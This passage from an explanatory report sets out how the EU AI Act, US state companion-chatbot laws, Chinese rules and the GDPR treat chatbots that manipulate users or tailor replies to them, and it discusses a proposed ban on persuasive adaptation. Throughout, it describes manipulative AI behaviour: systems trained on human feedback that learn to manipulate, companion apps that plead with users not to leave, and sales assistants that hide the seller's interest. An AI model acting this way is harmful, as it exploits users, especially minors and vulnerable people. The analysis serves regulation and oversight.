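The ban also doesn't require anyone to intend the manipulation. The European Commission says a system can learn to manipulate people because training on human feedback rewards it, as happened in Williams and colleagues' simulation. The Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot that pushes some users into dangerous habits, such as exercising hard without rest or water. The ban can apply even if only certain users are affected, so a company couldn't defend itself by showing that its chatbot was harmless on average. But the Commission makes an exception for incidental manipulation if the provider has taken appropriate precautions. It is unclear how much testing for sycophancy would count as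 appropriate.

Regulators normally consider the effect on an average member of the group concerned, but when manipulation is highly personalised, they can consider specific individuals instead. This matters for chat systems because a reply tailored to one user may influence that person even if it would not affect most people.

The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Whether it is significant depends on factors such as its severity, how long it lasts, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The Commission contrasts two companion apps. One might be banned because it makes its users emotionally dependent, which could lead to suicidal behaviour. The other is also human-like and engaging, but it is allowed because it is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. In practice, the same app could cause such harm or dependence in some users but not others.

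Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that take advantage of people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a "specific social or economic situation". The conditions on distorted behaviour and significant harm apply here too, but a regulator doesn't have to show that the system impaired an informed decision. Temporary unemployment and excessive debt may count as vulnerabilities, but loneliness doesn't, because anyone can be lonely. Exploiting loneliness could still break Article 5(1)(a).

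One of the Commission's examples is an algorithm that targets adverts for predatory financial products at people in poor postcodes who are desperate for money. The case of the woman who needs a loan by Friday is similar but less clear, because the Commission interprets a "specific" situation as membership of a vulnerable group, and one late rent payment may not put her in one. If she already has more debt than she can manage and the expensive loan is likely to ruin her, the case against the lender is much stronger.

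*Regulating AI* (Zhong et al., 2024) notes that critics consider Article 5 too weak, and it proposes changes to both bans. The harm condition clearly limits what the bans can do about everyday persuasion.

### What Article 50 requires people to be told

Under Article 50(1), providers must design chat systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is already obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. In the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), "obvious" means there is almost no doubt. It isn't enough that most people have heard of chatbots.

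One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough, but a line in the terms and conditions is not. The Commission thinks providers will probably need to add reminders in riskier settings, including companion apps, financial advice and conversations with people in distress. The system must also identify itself as an AI if someone asks.

None of this shows people what the system is trying to achieve, what it has inferred about them or how that has changed its replies. Article 50(3) comes closer by requiring the operator of an emotion-recognition system to tell people that it is in use. But the Act defines emotion recognition as inference from biometric data, such as a face, voice or pulse. So a commercial version of Wei and colleagues' headset chatbot would probably need such a notice, but a chatbot that detects fear in a typed sentence would not.

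The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). It didn't delay the duty to tell people they are talking to an AI, which has applied since 2 August 2026. According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, the Omnibus postponed only one Article 50 duty, which is to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, and only for systems already on the market. That extension ended on 2 December 2026, so all of Article 50 now applies.

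### Three invented cases

| Condition in Article 5(1)(a) | Companion pleads with an adult who is leaving | Shop assistant secretly tailors its pitch | Tutor simplifies its language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative or deceptive technique | Probably | Uncertain | No |
| Materially distorted behaviour | Uncertain | Uncertain | No |
| Significant harm likely | Only in serious cases | Rarely | No |
| Likely result | Banned in serious cases | Allowed under the AI Act, but perhaps not under consumer law | Allowed |

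In the first case, a man tells his companion app that he is going to bed, and it replies with a plea not to be left alone. Playing on his sympathy could still be purposefully manipulative even though he can see the tactic. It is harder to say whether the reply materially distorts his behaviour, because the Commission requires more than a minor influence. Even the most effective reply in the farewell experiment kept people for less than a minute and a half longer than a neutral goodbye did.

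One late night isn't significant harm either. But cumulative effects count, so the result could change if the app sent pleading messages every night and he stopped sleeping properly or seeing his friends. A regulator would then need evidence that the messages contributed to this, since the ban doesn't cover harm caused by other things in his life that the company couldn't have foreseen. The case would be easier if the user were 13, because Article 5(1)(b) would then apply and the Commission accepts that harm that is minor for an adult can be significant for a child.

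In the second case, a woman shopping for a pushchair says that this is her first baby and she is nervous. The assistant recommends an expensive model and emphasizes its safety. It doesn't mention that the shop earns more from this model, or that it emphasized safety because of what she said.

The European Commission describes lawful persuasion as open about the system's objectives, and this pitch isn't. But a pitch can fail to meet that description without being banned. Paying €80 too much for a good pushchair doesn't cause her significant harm.

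Consumer law is more promising because the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading and aggressive selling without requiring significant harm. A regulator only has to show that a practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision, and even accurate information can count as misleading because of how the seller presents it. The directive could therefore cover an assistant that adds caveats only to products nobody is paying it to promote, as the one in the book experiment mostly did. The shop's hidden financial interest is probably the easiest part of the pushchair pitch to challenge. The shop is much less likely to have to disclose that it chose an argument because the customer sounded nervous, since human sales staff choose arguments this way all the time.

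The tutor in the third case detects that a ten-year-old writes in short, simple sentences, and it replies in the same style without telling her it is doing so. As a child, she belongs to a group that Article 5(1)(b) protects, but the tutor isn't exploiting her age and is unlikely to harm her. The Commission lists systems that help children learn among those the ban doesn't affect.

If the tutor used a webcam at school to judge whether she was frustrated, it would probably break a separate part of Article 5, which bans inferring emotions in schools except for medical or safety reasons. If it gave her easier work because it misread her dialect, that would be bad teaching and possibly discrimination, but the Commission doesn't automatically treat accidental bias as exploitation.

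### Companion-chatbot laws in the United States

Several American states have gone further than the EU in naming specific tactics. New York and California passed companion-chatbot laws in 2025. Washington and Oregon followed in March 2026, but their laws don't take effect until 1 January 2027, according to *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) by the law firm Mayer Brown.

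| State | In force | Notice that it is an AI | Limits on tactics that keep people talking | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | November 2025 | At the start and every three hours | None | Attorney general |
| California (SB 243) | January 2026 | If a reasonable person could be misled, and always for known minors | None as specific as Washington's or Oregon's | Lawsuits by injured users |
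| Washington (HB 2225) | January 2027 | At the start and every three hours, or every hour for minors | Yes, for minors | The state's consumer protection law |
| Oregon (SB 1546) | January 2027 | If a reasonable person could be misled, and every three hours for minors | Yes, for minors | Lawsuits by injured users, for at least $1,000 per violation |

All four laws also require operators to have a procedure for responding when users talk about suicide or self-harm. California's law requires operators to give known minors a reminder every three hours to take a break, but the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) notes that this law lacks the stronger limits on manipulative engagement found in the two newer laws.

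The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires operators to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" aimed at minors. These include excessive praise designed to create attachment, prompts to come back for emotional support, and simulated guilt or loneliness when a minor tries to leave. The provision on prompts to come back could cover some of the unsolicited messages that companion apps send.

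The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) similarly requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a companion from pretending to be distressed or trying to arouse guilt or sympathy when a minor wants to end a conversation, use the app less or delete their account. Operators must also take reasonable measures to prevent rewards meant to maximise the time a minor spends with the companion.

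These rules would cover several of the tactics in the farewell audit, but perhaps not the one that kept people longest, in which a companion arouses curiosity by hinting at something left unsaid. Oregon's rule about leaving doesn't mention curiosity. Washington's list isn't exhaustive and includes statements designed to discourage breaks, so it might cover the hint. But the technique must also start or prolong an emotional relationship, and a company could argue that one teasing remark doesn't.

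The larger gap is that both sets of limits cover only minors, so neither would have protected the adults in the farewell experiment. Washington's limits apply if the operator knows the user is under 18 or aims the chatbot at minors. Oregon's apply if the operator knows or has reason to believe the user is under 18.

Both laws use adaptation to define a companion. Oregon defines it as a system that retains information from earlier conversations to personalise later ones, asks unprompted questions about emotional topics and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. Washington's broader definition refers to "adaptive, human-like responses" and an ability to sustain a relationship. But neither state requires operators to tell people that a companion's replies adapt to them.

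More states may follow or may already have done so. The law firm Baker Botts (2026) counted 78 chatbot bills in 27 states in 2026.

### China's rules and the first enforcement cases

According to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026), five Chinese government agencies issued final rules on 10 April 2026 for AI services that imitate people, and the rules took effect on 15 July. They cover systems that simulate a human personality and communication style in continuing emotional interactions. The state news agency Xinhua reports in *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) that these services may not produce content for minors that could encourage unsafe behaviour, trigger extreme emotions or promote harmful habits. In Chinese discussion of the rules, emotional dependence is considered one of the main risks, which makes the rules similar to the American laws.

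Regulators have begun to take action against chatbot companies, but the best-known cases have not settled how far a system may adapt to its users. Italy's data protection authority fined the company behind Replika €5 million in 2025. The case concerned the company's legal basis for using people's data, what it told them about that use, and how it checked their ages. Replika's ability to respond to a person's feelings was part of the background, but the fine didn't establish a rule about it.

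In the United States, Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle lawsuits over the suicides of minors, according to Skila AI (2026). Settlements don't produce a ruling on whether the chatbot's design was unlawful. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, has also been studying seven chatbot companies, but the study itself doesn't accuse them of breaking the law.

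### Does anyone have to disclose the adaptation?

None of the AI and companion laws described above contains a general duty to tell people that a chat system is adapting its replies to them. Oregon does require operators to take reasonable measures to stop a companion from materially misrepresenting its capabilities to minors, including when they ask about them directly. An operator might break this rule if its companion used a child's earlier chats but told the child it had no memory, though probably not if the companion never mentioned its memory.

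European data protection law goes further in some cases. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting their health, interests, behaviour or economic situation. If the pushchair shop recorded that a customer was nervous and used this to choose its next offer, it would probably be profiling her. It would have to explain what it uses her data for. She could also object at any time to profiling for direct marketing, and the shop would then have to stop.

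The GDPR has stricter rules for fully automated decisions that have legal effects or affect someone to a similar degree, such as rejecting a loan application. The company must tell the person that the decision is automated and give them meaningful information about the logic behind it. These rules could also apply to a lender's assistant that only changes the order of the loans, even though the customer still chooses. European data protection authorities have said that even targeted advertising can sometimes have a large enough effect, for example when someone in financial difficulty keeps seeing adverts for high-interest loans.

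These rules were not written for ongoing conversations. A company can state in a privacy notice that it personalises its service without telling users which replies changed or why. The rules are even harder to apply to implicit personalisation. If a model suggests a shorter holiday because someone's spelling makes them seem poor, nobody has recorded that they are poor, and the company may not know that the model made the inference. It isn't clear whether this counts as evaluating the person.

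European law requires online sellers to tell consumers when they have used automated decision-making to personalise a price. The shop would therefore have to tell the nervous mother if it used her data to charge her more, but no equivalent rule applies if it used the same data to choose an argument that makes her willing to pay more.

### Rosenberg's proposed ban

Rosenberg would restrict the adaptation itself. In an article for the online journal of CEPA, a think tank, he argues that regulators should at least ban AI systems from using "real-time human feedback for persuasive purposes", including both what people say and the emotions they show. He also complains that the EU's AI Act addresses such influence only indirectly, for example by limiting biometric sensing.

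His ban would be much simpler to apply than Article 5 in one respect, because a regulator wouldn't have to prove significant harm or a distorted decision. It would clearly cover the pushchair assistant, which chose its sales pitch in response to the customer's nervousness.

But useful conversations also depend on people's reactions, and many involve persuasion. Someone who wants to stop smoking may ask a chatbot to talk them out of buying cigarettes. If they reply that they only smoke when stressed at work, a good answer has to take that into account. An AI tutor also tries to change a pupil's beliefs, and can't correct a misunderstanding without responding to it. Read literally, Rosenberg's ban would limit both systems to prepared text.

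A ban could instead apply only when the system is pursuing a goal that isn't the user's. The smoker chose to be persuaded, whereas the pushchair shop has its own reasons for promoting an expensive model. This is a better rule, but commercial conversations often serve both sides. If a customer says that a pushchair is too heavy and the assistant suggests a lighter one, it is using her reaction to make a sale but also doing what she wants.

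Compliance would also be hard to check. An operator could tell the model to ignore a customer's objections when recommending something, but such instructions don't always work, as Yan and colleagues found when they told models to ignore demographics.

Narrower rules would be easier to enforce. A regulator could forbid sales systems from using facial expressions or heart rates, since an operator has to add these to the input deliberately. It could also forbid companies from training a model on whether its replies led to a purchase, and inspect their training records to check. Or it could require companies to keep sponsored messages outside the assistant's replies, as OpenAI says it does with ChatGPT's adverts.

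Rosenberg's proposed ban, even if perfectly enforced, might leave much of the persuasion in place, since a chatbot can make many claims or disparage rival products without responding to the person. The ban makes most sense where someone's reaction reveals a weakness or a wish that the operator wants to override, such as when they say goodbye. A rule for goodbyes is also easier to write, because outside an emergency a companion app has little legitimate reason to argue with someone who wants to leave.
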